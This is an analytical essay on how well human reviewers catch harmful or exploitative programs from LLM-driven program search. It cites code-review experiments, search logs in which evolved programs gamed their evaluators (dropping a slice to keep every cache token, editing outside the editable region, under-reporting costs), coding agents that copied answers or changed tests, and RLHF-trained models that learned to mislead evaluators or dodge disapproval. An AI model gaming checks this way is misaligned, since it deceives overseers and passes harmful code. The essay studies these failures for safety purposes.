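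On average, the model's comments covered 42% of the planted faults. Developers who started with these comments found a median of 50%, the same as developers who started without them. They would have reached about 71% if they had found half of the faults the comments missed. They kept most of the model's comments and added many observations about minor matters, but hardly any about the planted faults the model had missed. They also took longer, averaging 56 minutes compared with 42, and were no more confident in the result.

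The reason seems to be that the model's comments largely determined where people looked. Developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines of code in total, and different people chose different lines. Those who started with the model's comments covered 371 lines, mostly near the places the model had flagged.

GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the 42% figure is out of date, but the effect on reviewers' attention may persist with newer models. In a third set of reviews, the researchers gave developers a list that covered every planted fault and told them that a machine had written it. The developers usually kept the entire list and again concentrated on the lines it mentioned. This is fine when the list is complete, but a model that finds nearly every ordinary bug could still miss the effect on the town's water supply, and a reviewer who has just read twelve correct comments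 about the code is unlikely to think about cooling plants.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the automated comments only after they have finished their own reading. This takes some time but preserves the main benefit of having a person involved.

Reviewers' attention also seems easy to steer through file order. The same paper summarizes an experiment in which 106 people reviewed several files. Changing only the order of the files substantially changed which bugs they found, and they did better on the files they saw first.

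### What planted faults cannot measure

All of these experiments test whether people can find a fault that is visible in the program's text, such as the line that writes the password into the log. The truck-loading rule has no faulty line, and none of the experiments required participants to supply outside facts such as the heat in the yard. The experiments therefore do not directly measure how often people foresee a program's effects on the outside world.

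They also make the last of the reviewer's four steps almost effortless. A reviewer who realizes that a log will contain passwords doesn't need to think hard about whether this is bad. It is often less clear whether a side effect is bad. For example, a scheduler that uses more water on hot days may be harmless in one town and a serious problem in another.

Interaction effects are even harder to study this way, because they don't come from any single program. In interviews and survey answers, developers told Braz and Bacchelli that they had trouble with a much milder version of the problem, seeing interactions between parts of the same system, because a review shows only the part that changed. Seven of the ten developers interviewed assumed that another component or team was handling security. This assumption is sometimes correct, as with Borg's earlier check on which machines have room, but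 a reviewer has to know that the other component does what is assumed.

The experiments also record only whether reviewers reported a fault, not whether they would have rejected the program. A reviewer could mention the password in the log and still approve the code, so the false approval rate might be higher than the share of reviewers who missed the fault. It might also be lower, if some reviewers who missed the fault would have rejected the code for an unrelated reason. Because every participant received faulty code, the experiments can't show how often reviewers would reject a good program, and a reviewer who objected to everything would have scored very well.

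Tufano and colleagues compare their work with nine earlier experiments on code review, all of which included students and four of which used only students. The three experiments on security relied mainly on working developers, but in the two that Braz led, these were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code for a product that didn't exist. Their reward was a five-dollar donation to charity, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the password experiment did not finish it. People who will be responsible for a program if it fails would probably read it more carefully.

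Other differences make the experiments easier than reviewing an evolved program. People wrote the code, so its names and structure mostly reflect what its author meant, whereas the Borg function uses the name "residual" for a used share. The programs were also fairly short, and nobody had selected them for getting past a reviewer.

In a better experiment, researchers could give reviewers an evolved program that caused a known side effect, along with a realistic description of where it would run, and ask whether they would approve it and why. Other reviewers could get a program with no such effect, to measure unnecessary rejections. The reviewers would have to know the setting, which makes the experiment expensive, and the result would apply only to harms that somebody had eventually discovered.

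### Whether experts would do better

A defender of human review can fairly reply that a company would ask an expert, not an anonymous volunteer, to approve the program that runs its data centers, and would give her as much time as she needed.

The most direct support comes from a small test that Braz and colleagues ran while preparing the password experiment. Two security engineers, with five and two years of experience, read the code knowing that the review was about security. Each pointed out both faults before looking at the checklist. Among ordinary participants who had the same instruction and no checklist, at most 46% found both. If the engineers had been no better than these participants, the chance of both succeeding would have been at most about one in five. This is encouraging, but two people are too few to settle much.

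Some evidence also supports giving reviewers more time. Participants who spent longer on that code were more likely to notice the password in the log, though not the use of MD5. However, finding the problem may have lengthened the review, since reviewers who find a problem also spend time writing about it. In the vacation experiment, the length of the review made no clear difference.

Neither of the experiments led by Braz found that people with more years in the profession were significantly better at finding the faults. Tufano and colleagues found no such advantage either, but developers with more years of experience were significantly more confident in their reviews. A company that chooses its reviewer by seniority may therefore get a more confident review that is no more accurate.

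Knowledge of the particular danger seems to help. In the vacation experiment, participants were more likely to find the vulnerability if they habitually thought about vulnerabilities when writing code or if they often reviewed code. The best example comes from the password experiment, where only one of the 33 people who read the code noticed the log without being told to think about security. That person worked at a bank that regularly emailed employees warnings about sensitive information, such as card numbers, ending up in logs.

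For an evolved program, the corresponding knowledge is about the place where the program will run, and someone who works there often has it. Finding enough reviewers need not be a serious obstacle either, since a company that adopts only a few evolved programs a year could review each one carefully. Having experts review every code change is harder. One developer interviewed by Braz and Bacchelli said their company had too few security experts to do this, and only 12% of the people surveyed had experts reviewing their changes.

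Since the dispatcher may not read code, it is sensible to have a programmer and the dispatcher talk. Braz and colleagues mention interviews in which twelve industry experts discussed how to find security problems, and many of the most effective techniques involved one person questioning another. A programmer could tell the dispatcher that the new rule will leave more trucks standing half-loaded, and the dispatcher could ask how long they will stand there. In the experiments, each reviewer worked alone and could not ask anyone questions.

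## What records of search runs show about faults and how they were found

People chose all the faults in the experiments on reviewers. A program search produces its own faults, and some researchers have published what went wrong in their runs, often with the code and how they noticed the problem. Most of these faults are evaluator exploits.

Such exploits are older than language models. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes GenProg, an earlier system that evolved programs by random changes. When the task was to sort a list, GenProg produced a program that returned an empty one, because the evaluator checked only that the output was in order. Anyone who read that program would have seen the problem at once, but the exploits in recent records are often harder to see.

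### A missing slice in a cache program

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in the KV cache. For long prompts, the cache can use more memory than the model itself, so engineers want rules that discard the least useful tokens. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes using OpenEvolve to search for such rules. Each candidate gives every token a score, and a short function then picks the tokens to keep. The evaluator runs a language model with the reduced cache on tasks with long prompts and returns the model's average result out of 100.

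Four of these searches started from the same seed and ran for 500 iterations each, with different settings. The researchers then gave the winning rule from each search a full test in which it had to discard 88% of the tokens. Two of the four rules scored 95.6. The same model scored 95.7 with its whole cache and 69.2 with ChunkKV, one of the better existing rules.

The researchers found the two results suspiciously close to the score with nothing discarded. They added a probe that recorded which tokens each program kept, and it showed that both programs kept all of them. Only then did they find the cause, in the last line of the function that picks the tokens. The seed program's version of that line comes first here, and the evolved version second:

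```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # seed
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # evolved
```

Here `k` is the number of tokens to keep, about 490 for a prompt of 4,096 tokens. The function `np.argpartition` rearranges the tokens' positions so that the `k` highest-scoring ones come last, but it doesn't remove the others. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, and `k` is 2. Counting from zero, as Python does, the function returns the positions 0, 2, 3, 1. The last line of the seed program ended with `[-k:]`, which keeps only the last `k` entries, in this case 3 and 1. The search dropped those five characters, so the resulting program returned all four positions and discarded nothing.

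The evaluator never compared the number of tokens kept with the number allowed. The researchers added that check, put the slice back into both programs and tested them again. One scored 68.2, slightly below ChunkKV, and the other scored 27.0. The two had scored the same with the exploit, even though one rule was fairly good and the other nearly useless.

The fault was in the last line of a six-line function, and a programmer who knew `np.argpartition` could have found it without knowing anything about language models. But the line is easy to misread because it contains `-k`, ends a function named `select_tokens_to_keep`, and follows an earlier `return` that gives back every position on purpose, for prompts short enough to keep whole. The fault is also an omission, like the missing check for negative numbers that most of Braz's reviewers overlooked.

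The researchers don't report that anyone read the function before the score looked odd, so the case can't show whether a careful reviewer would have caught the fault. By the time they read the code, they knew the program kept everything and only had to find out why. This is much easier than reading an unfamiliar program and deciding whether anything is wrong with it.

The score aroused suspicion because the program had discarded nothing. A partial version of the same fault might have looked like a success. The project's best rule scored 84.6 when it kept 12% of the tokens and 94.0 when it kept 25%. A faulty program that used this rule but kept 25% under a 12% limit would have appeared to beat the correct version by more than nine points, and researchers hoping for a breakthrough could easily have believed that result.

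### The same fault in code closed to editing

In a later search of 1,500 iterations, the best program at iteration 1,073 scored 90.7, which the researchers considered a real improvement. By iteration 1,264 a new best program scored 95.6, the same as with no compression. The model had again removed the `[-k:]` slice from the selection function, although the seed program marked that function as outside the editable region.

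OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers, although the researchers had assumed it would. Its standard prompt did not mention them, and the software that applied the model's edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. Earlier in the run, the model had also cut a data structure outside the editable region from 22 fields to 5. By iteration 1,264 the search had abandoned the program from iteration 1,073, so the researchers retrieved it from the record of that earlier iteration and reported it as their result.

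A reviewer who read only the editable region of this evolved program would have seen a reasonable scoring rule and missed the fault. She might sensibly have done so to save time, since the rest of the file is supposed to be unchanged. Comparing the whole file with the seed takes a few seconds with standard tools and would have highlighted the line with the missing slice.

*Let the Barbarians In* recommends that models make limited edits instead of rewriting whole files, partly because the code outside the editable region then stays fixed. This is good advice only if the software enforces the boundary. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) describe a stronger protection, used in a search for faster ways to train a small language model. Each time their evaluator runs a candidate, it inserts its own test data and error formula, so the model's changes to either have no effect.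 They accept that this also rules out legitimate improvements to the formula.

### One exploit in 69 programs

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 600 search runs across five tasks and three search methods. Their main aim was to compare how many tokens the methods used, but they also checked whether the winning programs did what the tasks required.

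One task was to order 300 database transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible. The highest-scoring program reached about five times the baseline by scheduling only three transactions, which the evaluator accepted because it didn't count how many were scheduled.

In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the same score. A reviewer who rejected the winner and asked for the runner-up would have received the same fault in slightly different code, and she could have read dozens of programs before finding one without it. She would probably have recognized the exploit after the first few, but by then counting the transactions would have been quicker than reading another program.

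Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with such a program as their winner. The exploit still produced the headline result, because people who run many searches keep the best program from all of them. One search method seemed to do 5.06 times as well as asking the model for many independent programs, but with the exploits removed it did 1.02 times as well.

Oved and colleagues exposed the fault by re-running the programs and counting the transactions they placed. They only had to check programs that seemed to beat the best one without the fault, so this took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. They point out that they would have needed no re-runs if the original searches had stored one number per candidate, the share of the job it completed. They don't discuss the programs' code, so it is unclear how easily someone reading it would have noticed that most of the transactions were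 missing.

### A false price that re-running reproduced

Rerunning a program was not enough on another of their tasks, Cloudcast. The programs for this task plan how to copy data to several cloud data centers as cheaply as possible. Each program returns a plan that includes information about the network links it uses, and the evaluator calculated the cost from that information instead of from the network it had supplied. A program could therefore lower its calculated cost by understating the links' prices in its plan.

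Two of the 113 winning programs that the researchers could re-run misreported their prices in this way. Their plans delivered all the data, so they passed the check that had exposed the scheduling exploit, and each new run produced the same false price. The researchers could detect the error only by comparing the submitted links with the real network. The effect on the results was small, with one search method's advantage over independent sampling falling from 8% to 5%. When the researchers repeated the task with a different language model, three more winning programs misreported their prices.

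A second run can expose a fault only if it measures something the first one didn't. A reviewer is similarly limited by the information she has. She might see that a program attaches prices to its links and take this for ordinary bookkeeping, unless she also knew the real prices and knew that the evaluator accepted whatever the program submitted without checking it. That information was in the evaluator and the network data.

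Simple checks during the search did much to prevent faults or make them easy to find. In 22 of 120 runs on a task about serving requests to language models, the best program failed most of its requests, and some programs answered only 2%. The logs recorded the success rate, so the researchers could exclude these programs without running or reading them. On two geometry tasks, the evaluator confirmed that each answer was valid, and none of the 120 winners on either task was an exploit.

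### Exploits that resemble ordinary code

Some large language models consist of many smaller networks, called experts, spread across multiple GPUs. A load balancer decides how many copies of each expert to make and where to put them, so that no GPU has much more work than the others. *Let the Barbarians In* describes one search in which a program achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then changed the evaluator to require at least one copy of every expert.

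The same paper argues elsewhere that performance problems suit program search because correctness is easy to check, for example whether a load balancer schedules all its tasks. That check is easy, but the researchers added the similar rule about experts only after a program had exploited its absence.

A program for another task, assigning models to GPUs, is a better test of a reviewer's attention. The search had deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Python normally stops with an error when code uses a variable that doesn't exist, but this program caught the error and continued, so the limit no longer applied. Programmers often catch errors, usually to make software more reliable. To find this exploit, a reviewer would have to notice that the variable was missing and realize that the error handler was hiding its absence.

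The researchers don't explain how they noticed either fault. They report that they readily understood the evolved programs in all ten of their case studies, so they may have found some faults by reading the programs. They may also have started from the scores. In their own work on Cloudcast, a program cut the reported cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data, and a saving of that size would make most engineers suspicious.

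Some faults in these records are ordinary bugs, of the kind reviewers are used to looking for, rather than exploits. In a search for ways to control network congestion, one model wrote longer programs than another, and its programs contained memory errors that the other model's lacked.

### What gave the faults away

The table compares the main cases. It includes the fault in the fifty cache rules from *Vulcan*.

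| Program | Fault | Visibility in the text | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache rule, two early runs | Kept every token | Five missing characters in a six-line function | An implausible score, then a probe, then reading |
| KV cache rule, later run | Kept every token | The same omission, outside the editable region | A score equal to no compression, then reading |
| Transaction scheduler | Placed 3 of 300 transactions | Not described | Re-running and counting |
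| Cloudcast planner | Understated its prices | Unclear without the evaluator and the real network | Comparison with the real network |
| Request scheduler | Failed most requests | Not described | A success rate in the logs |
| Load balancer | Gave 97% of experts zero weight | Probably clear to a reader who asked whether every expert was in use | Not reported |
| GPU assignment | Removed the memory limit | Two changes that a reader had to connect | Not reported |
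| *Vulcan* cache rules | Stored too much data per object | Clear to a reader who knew how to count the data | Reading |

Only *Vulcan* clearly reports that reading exposed the fault. In the KV cache runs, the score first gave the researchers reason to suspect a fault, and reading then explained it. Reading was still useful there because they needed to know the cause to repair the programs and find out how good the rules really were.

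Some scores are so implausible that they reveal a fault without anyone reading the program. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) searched for programs that fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the circles' radii. The best valid score was about 2.636. When they switched off the AI reviewer that screened candidates, some programs scored more than 10¹⁰, and the researchers excluded every score above 3.

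A cutoff of this kind can't catch an exploit that reports 2.64. That score would look like a small new record, which is what people who run these searches hope to see. Careful reading could add the most here, because neither the score nor a simple filter would reveal the exploit. However, exploits that look like small improvements are also the most likely to be missing from the published records.

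### Human review beside other detectors

*EvilGenie* allows a more direct comparison between human review and other ways of finding exploits. It tests coding agents that work on one problem at a time, rather than program search, but the agents had similar opportunities to cheat. Gabor and colleagues gave them 154 hard programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder that contained most of the tests and the script that ran them. It could solve the problem honestly, copy the expected answers into its program, or change the tests.

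The researchers used three automatic detectors. One ran the program on tests that the agent had never seen, and another reported any change to the test files. The third, a language model called the "judge", received the problem and the finished program and decided from the text whether the program cheated. People then reviewed the flagged programs and some borderline ones, 27 cases in all, and spot-checked the others.

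Human review helped sort the programs that failed unseen tests. Fourteen programs passed all the tests the agent could see but failed at least one it couldn't. The reviewers classified seven of them as exploits, three as shortcuts that didn't solve the problem in general, and four as honest attempts that were too slow or had missed an unusual case. The test results alone could not show whether a program had cheated or made a mistake. Some bad programs also passed every test, including three other shortcuts.

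The researchers tested several models as the judge on 308 programs, including 12 exploits, from two of the agents. On problems with clear and correct tests, the judge based on GPT-5 missed no known exploits and raised one false alarm. It never ran the programs, so most exploits of this kind must be visible in the code. A program that copies answers, for example, usually contains strange constants or opens a file it doesn't need. This is encouraging for human review too, though people may be less thorough than a model when reading 308 programs.

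The judge and the human reviewers disagreed more often about problems whose tests were faulty or too strict. One program calculated the right number, then compared it with a list of known answers so that it could print the number with as many decimal places as the test required. The judge labeled this cheating. The reviewers knew that the tests required a different, arbitrary precision for each answer, and accepted the program. The judge's two misses both involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge hadn't seen the tests, so a program written to satisfy an incorrect test may have looked like an honest mistake.

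The fact that settled these disagreements was in the tests, just as the deciding fact about the Cloudcast prices was in the evaluator. A company that wants its reviewers to find exploits should therefore give them the evaluator along with the program.

*EvilGenie* can't show how many exploits human reviewers miss, because the researchers treated the human verdict as correct when they graded the judges. If an exploit had escaped every detector and the spot checks, they would have counted it as an honest program. They consider this unlikely, and they may be right for short contest problems. They also note that another study found such judges substantially worse on problems from large software projects, which have much more code to read and more complicated goals.

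### The symmetries in FunSearch's programs

The best evidence that people can notice what an evaluator leaves out concerns a useful property, not a fault. One problem researchers gave FunSearch was to build large cap sets, which are collections of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The evaluator checked that each set was valid and counted its points.

When the researchers read some of the high-scoring programs, they noticed symmetries in the code. A construction is symmetric if some rearrangement of it, such as swapping two of its coordinates, leaves it unchanged. The score did not reflect symmetry, since a symmetric set and an irregular set of the same size scored the same. Fawzi and Romera Paredes report that the researchers used the discovery to change the problem they gave FunSearch, which then found better solutions.

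A test would have revealed the symmetries only if someone had already thought to look for them. The researchers found them because the programs were short and clear enough to study, and the better results confirmed that the symmetries were real. This supports the main argument for human review.

*Let the Barbarians In* gives similar examples from computer systems. Its researchers recognized that one load balancer used an old method for dividing seats in Congress among the states, and that a transaction scheduler used a method for counting votes. Ideas from programs evolved to repair faulty network measurements helped people design a better algorithm themselves.

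All these discoveries concern how a program works. A mathematician can confirm a symmetry from the code and the definition of the problem, without knowing anything about the setting where the program will be used. Doing so completes only the first two of the reviewer's four steps, understanding the text and predicting the behavior.

The mathematicians also expected to find something interesting and could read for as long as they liked, whereas a reviewer who has to approve a program may stop once she sees nothing wrong. If the mathematicians had overlooked the symmetries, nobody would have known, so we can't tell from this success how often readers miss such things.

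### Why the records give no detection rate

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many faults the reviewers missed, but published records mostly list the faults that somebody found. If a laboratory describes ten faults, its programs may have contained eleven or a thousand. Researchers also choose which failures to publish, and they may favor dramatic exploits because these make better examples.

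The audit by Oved and colleagues includes totals, such as 3 exploits among 120 winning schedulers. These totals measure how often a search ends in a fault that a particular check can detect, but not how often a reader would have noticed the fault, because the audit relied on checks of the programs' behavior.

Researchers could still get the missing figure from the same logs by asking reviewers which of the winners they would approve. The audit has already established which winners fail its checks, and their faults, unlike those in most review experiments, came from a real search.

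Even this experiment would provide little evidence about external side effects. A candidate scheduler runs in a simulator that does not model the cooling plant or the town, so the logs cannot record any harm to the water supply. They also lack interaction effects, because an evaluator normally runs one candidate at a time, without the competitor's scheduler. The absence of such harms from the records is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

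Programs with unmodeled consequences would also be less likely to arouse suspicion. The KV cache programs looked suspicious because they appeared to discard 88% of the tokens and lose almost nothing, which no rule could do. A scheduler that shortens waiting times but drains a reservoir has a believable score because the improvement in waiting times is real.

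## What happens when programs are selected for passing review

Experiments on reviewers measure how often people notice a fault in a program that has one. A company about to install an evolved program instead needs to know how likely an approved program is to be harmful. This depends on how often the search produces harmful programs as well as on how good the reviewer is.

### How far one review shifts the odds

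These invented figures show how much the search matters. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of harmful programs and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. The table shows the results of reviewing 1,000 candidates, first when 5% are harmful and then when half are harmful because the score strongly favors such programs.

| | 5% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful programs approved | 20 of 50 | 200 of 500 |
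| Good programs approved | 855 of 950 | 450 of 500 |
| Harmful share of approved programs | 2.3% | 30.8% |

The reviewers are equally accurate in both columns, approving 40% of harmful programs and 90% of good ones. Approval therefore multiplies the odds that a program is harmful by 4/9, whatever the odds were before review.

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) describes review with the same mathematics. A program's share of the approved programs is its original share multiplied by its chance of approval, rescaled so that the shares add up to one. A reviewer who rejects good and harmful programs at the same rate therefore leaves the proportion of harmful programs unchanged, however strict she is. This means that wrongly rejecting good programs affects safety too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often judge correct programs to violate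 their requirements. If such a reviewer caught 60% of harmful programs but rejected 40% of good ones, 3.4% of the approved programs in the first column would be harmful, instead of 2.3%.

After a rejection, the company will probably ask the search for another program. If every new program comes from the same mix, trying again doesn't change the share of approved programs that are harmful, but it makes the company more likely to install a harmful one. When half the candidates are harmful and the company submits only one, it installs a harmful program 20% of the time, installs a good one 45% of the time, and keeps its old program the other 35%. If it keeps submitting programs until a reviewer approves one, it installs a harmful program 30.8% of the time.

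Real searches can do worse, because the next program may have the same fault, as with the 69 transaction schedulers that shared one exploit. If a company submitted three programs with this kind of shared fault to three different reviewers, each with a 60% chance of noticing it, there would be a 78% chance that at least one program would pass.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than the first

Additional reviewers tend to miss the same harms as the first, because some harms are much harder to see in a program's text than others. If each reviewer caught 60% of the harmful programs the previous ones had missed, three reviewers would let only 6.4% through, but because their misses overlap, the actual share is likely to be higher.

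Suppose that 80% of harms are visible in the text, and any reviewer catches these 75% of the time. The other 20% depend on facts that no reviewer knows, such as the source of the cooling water, so nobody catches them. The first reviewer still catches 60% of all harms (0.8 × 0.75), but later reviewers catch a much smaller share of the harms that remain.

| Reviewer | Share of remaining harms caught | Harms still missed | Harms missed if all reviewers caught 60% |
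|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 37.5% | 25% | 16% |
| Third | 15% | 21.25% | 6.4% |

Adding reviewers cannot bring the missed share below 20%, because a fifth of the initial harms are invisible to them. These invisible harms make up half of what remains after the first review and 94% after the third. Their share rises because reviewers remove most of the harms they can see, not because anyone has hidden anything.

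This qualifies a proposal in *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents can replace human reviewers. To reduce missed defects, the paper recommends running several independent agents, potentially with different models and prompts, and requiring them all to agree before approval. Different models may well catch different bugs, but they will all miss the same side effect if none of them has information about where the water comes from.

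A different kind of check can catch more harms than another reader, though not always at first. Suppose a probe detects half of the invisible harms and none of the visible ones. After one review, it would catch 25% of the remaining harms, fewer than a second reviewer would. After two reviews, it would catch 40%, compared with 15% for a third reviewer. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites earlier research which similarly found that automated checkers that run code and those that only read it have complementary strengths and work best together. A second reader who knows something the first one doesn't, like the dispatcher in the truck example, would also help, because he may easily see harms that were invisible to the programmer.

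### Reviewing once and feeding verdicts back

So far, the reviewers have only decided whether the company used programs that the search had already finished. Their verdicts had no effect on what the search proposed. Many teams will be tempted to let the verdicts influence which programs the search produces next. They might delete a rejected program from the archive and continue the search, put the reviewers' comments into the model's prompt, or train a second model to predict the reviewers' verdicts and add its prediction to the score.

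Another invented example shows what this can do. At the start, 5% of programs are harmful, and a fifth of those harms are invisible. Harm raises the score, so in each round harmful programs leave 20% more descendants than good ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, reviewers never reject a good program, and descendants inherit their parents' harms. After 20 rounds:

- Without any review, 67% of the programs are harmful.
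- If reviewers read the programs once, at the end, 45% of those they approve are harmful.
- If reviewers judge every program in every round, 29% are harmful, and practically all of those harms are invisible.

Feeding reviewers' verdicts back into the search removes the most harm in this example, but it also makes a final review much less effective. Reviewers who would have caught 60% of harms at the start catch almost none of those that remain, because the search has already eliminated the programs they would have rejected. A company that still expected a 60% detection rate would greatly overestimate how much its final review catches.

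The example also assumes that a visible harm stays visible as programs change. In a real search, the language model constantly rewrites programs, and some rewrites happen to make the same behavior harder to follow. If reviewers reject the clear version and accept the obscure one, the search will build on the obscure one. This can happen whenever programs vary in how they are written and that variation affects reviewers' decisions, even if the model doesn't understand what reviewers look for.

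It's usually safer to turn what a reviewer found into a test of behavior than to select programs for passing review, because a program that looks right but behaves wrongly can pass review but would fail the test. After the KV cache exploit, for example, researchers added a token count.

Scoring every candidate program for readability, for example by rewarding short functions and clear names, applies a weaker pressure of the same kind. This may help reviewers understand a program and predict its behavior, but it won't help them foresee its effects on the outside world. A program can also score well on crude measures without becoming clearer. If the score counts comments, for instance, the search can add incorrect ones.

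Feedback fails most completely when the reviewer changes along with the programs it reviews. In each round of their experiment, Song and colleagues had small code models write programs, selected 5,000 of them, and trained the models on those. They selected programs with fixed checks in some runs, such as whether the code compiled, and had the model judge its own programs in others. All the models ended up worse than they started, but the fixed checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. In the clearest failure, a model that judged its own programs with a yes or no accepted more and more of them while its scores on programming benchmarks fell.

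The fixed checks in that study were meant to imitate human review, but no people took part. Most program searches also don't retrain the language model during the search, so the result is mainly a warning to developers who train new models on code that older models wrote and approved.

### How much a few verdicts can teach a search

A company that reviews only five or ten programs during a search might reasonably doubt that so few verdicts could have much effect. A verdict of "accept" or "reject" carries at most one bit of information, so *k* verdicts carry at most *k* bits. Ten verdicts can come in 1,024 (2¹⁰) sequences, so the search can respond to them in at most 1,024 ways. By comparison, Klarna's search received scores for nearly 6,000 candidates, and each score could take many more than two values.

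This limits how far the verdicts can shift the result. Suppose that under any fixed sequence of verdicts, chosen without looking at the programs, the search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending with a particular invisible harm. Three real verdicts select one of eight sequences, so they can raise that chance to at most 8 in 1,000. The limit doubles with each verdict, so after ten verdicts it exceeds 100% and no longer rules anything out.

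The argument is correct when reviewers give only a verdict, but they often explain their decisions, and one sentence about what is wrong can convey far more than one bit. A model trained on the reviewer's verdicts can also evaluate every candidate in the search, although its predictions contain no more information about the reviewer than those verdicts do.

The more serious weakness is that the argument covers only the verdicts people give during this search. The language model that proposes the programs may have learned from many earlier verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so its answers earn higher predicted ratings. A model trained this way writes every program using habits that people approved of.

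Companies can collect enormous amounts of approval data. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its code-suggestion model on which suggestions users accept and reject, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Even if only one request in a thousand produced a useful verdict, Cursor would get 400,000 verdicts a day. It also retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions, in a cycle of about five hours. In one comparison, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

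Composer also learned to avoid disapproval without doing better work. According to AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026), it began issuing broken commands on hard tasks because Cursor had been removing malformed outputs from its training data, so these failures went unpenalized. According to Daily Dose of DS, it also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor corrected the rewards in both cases. Both habits arose because developers rewarded the model according to people's reactions, though neither made bad code look good.

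Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how such habits can grow, using the example of models agreeing with users who are wrong. To a first approximation, training increases this tendency if, among the answers the model already gives, those that agree with the user receive a higher average reward than the others. A small bias in people's ratings can create that difference.

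The same reasoning applies to harmful programs. Raters approve these programs more often when the harm is hard to see, so training on their approval favors hidden harm over open harm, even though raters want neither. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that stops agreement from increasing, but developers have to name the trait they want to penalize, and they can't name a harm nobody has noticed.

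### Programs that became harder to judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes faulty programs harder for people to recognize. They never instructed the model to mislead anyone. They studied programming and questions about long stories, and the programming experiment is more relevant here.

The researchers began with DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a code model with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it to imitate correct solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises with an average of 34 tests each. They then needed a reward to stand in for human approval, but had too few human ratings of programs to train a model to predict them.

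Instead, they watched evaluators judge programs in a pilot study and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model based only on whether its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, meaning the two that the original model's programs passed most often. This crude measure correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than they correlated with actual correctness (0.49).

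Ten college students with Python experience then judged programs from the model before and after this training, on 250 randomly chosen problems. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. They didn't know which version of the model had written each program, and they earned more for correct and confident answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
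| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, the false approval rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. For a fair comparison, the researchers calculated this only on problems that both versions of the model had got wrong. The overall approval rate rose by 14.3 points, although the trained model's programs were barely more likely to be correct. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes when reviewing the trained model's programs. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each of these programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra mistakes weren't due to less effort.

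Wen and colleagues found several reasons for the change. Incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, whereas some from the trained model passed all three to five tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named functions that each do one part of the job) and more paths through the code. In one example, the original model put its logic in a short function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find the error. The trained model answered the same problem with nested loops and conditions. Its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues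 think that evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests and wrongly judged the program correct.

The reward did not depend on how readable the code was, so a program that was hard to follow and passed two easy tests earned as much as a clear one.

The false approval rate rose by a factor of about 1.6. In the first example in this section, a score that favored harmful programs raised the odds of harm among the candidates by a factor of 19, an invented figure. The example illustrates how a program search with a badly chosen score could do more damage by producing many harmful programs than by making reviewers somewhat worse at spotting them.

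### Doubts about the experiment

There were only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The problems were exercises with right and wrong answers, so the results concern incorrect programs and don't show whether reviewers would notice side effects in correct ones. The evaluators could also run the code, and misleading test results contributed to their false approvals, so reviewers who only read the programs might have been more cautious or more confused.

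The reward was also unusual because it came from two easy tests, which are closer to a weak evaluator than to a person's opinion. The experiment is therefore partly evidence about what happens when a model trains against weak tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's work improved, and its incorrect answers misled people far less often. This suggests that a more thorough evaluator in a program search can make faults less common and the remaining ones easier to notice.

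*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports more serious problems with the study's code and experiments. In the experiment with stories, the software cut off the text so early that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward never saw the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues provided the full story, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while doing worse. They tested only one of the experiment's two reward models and did not repeat the human evaluations.

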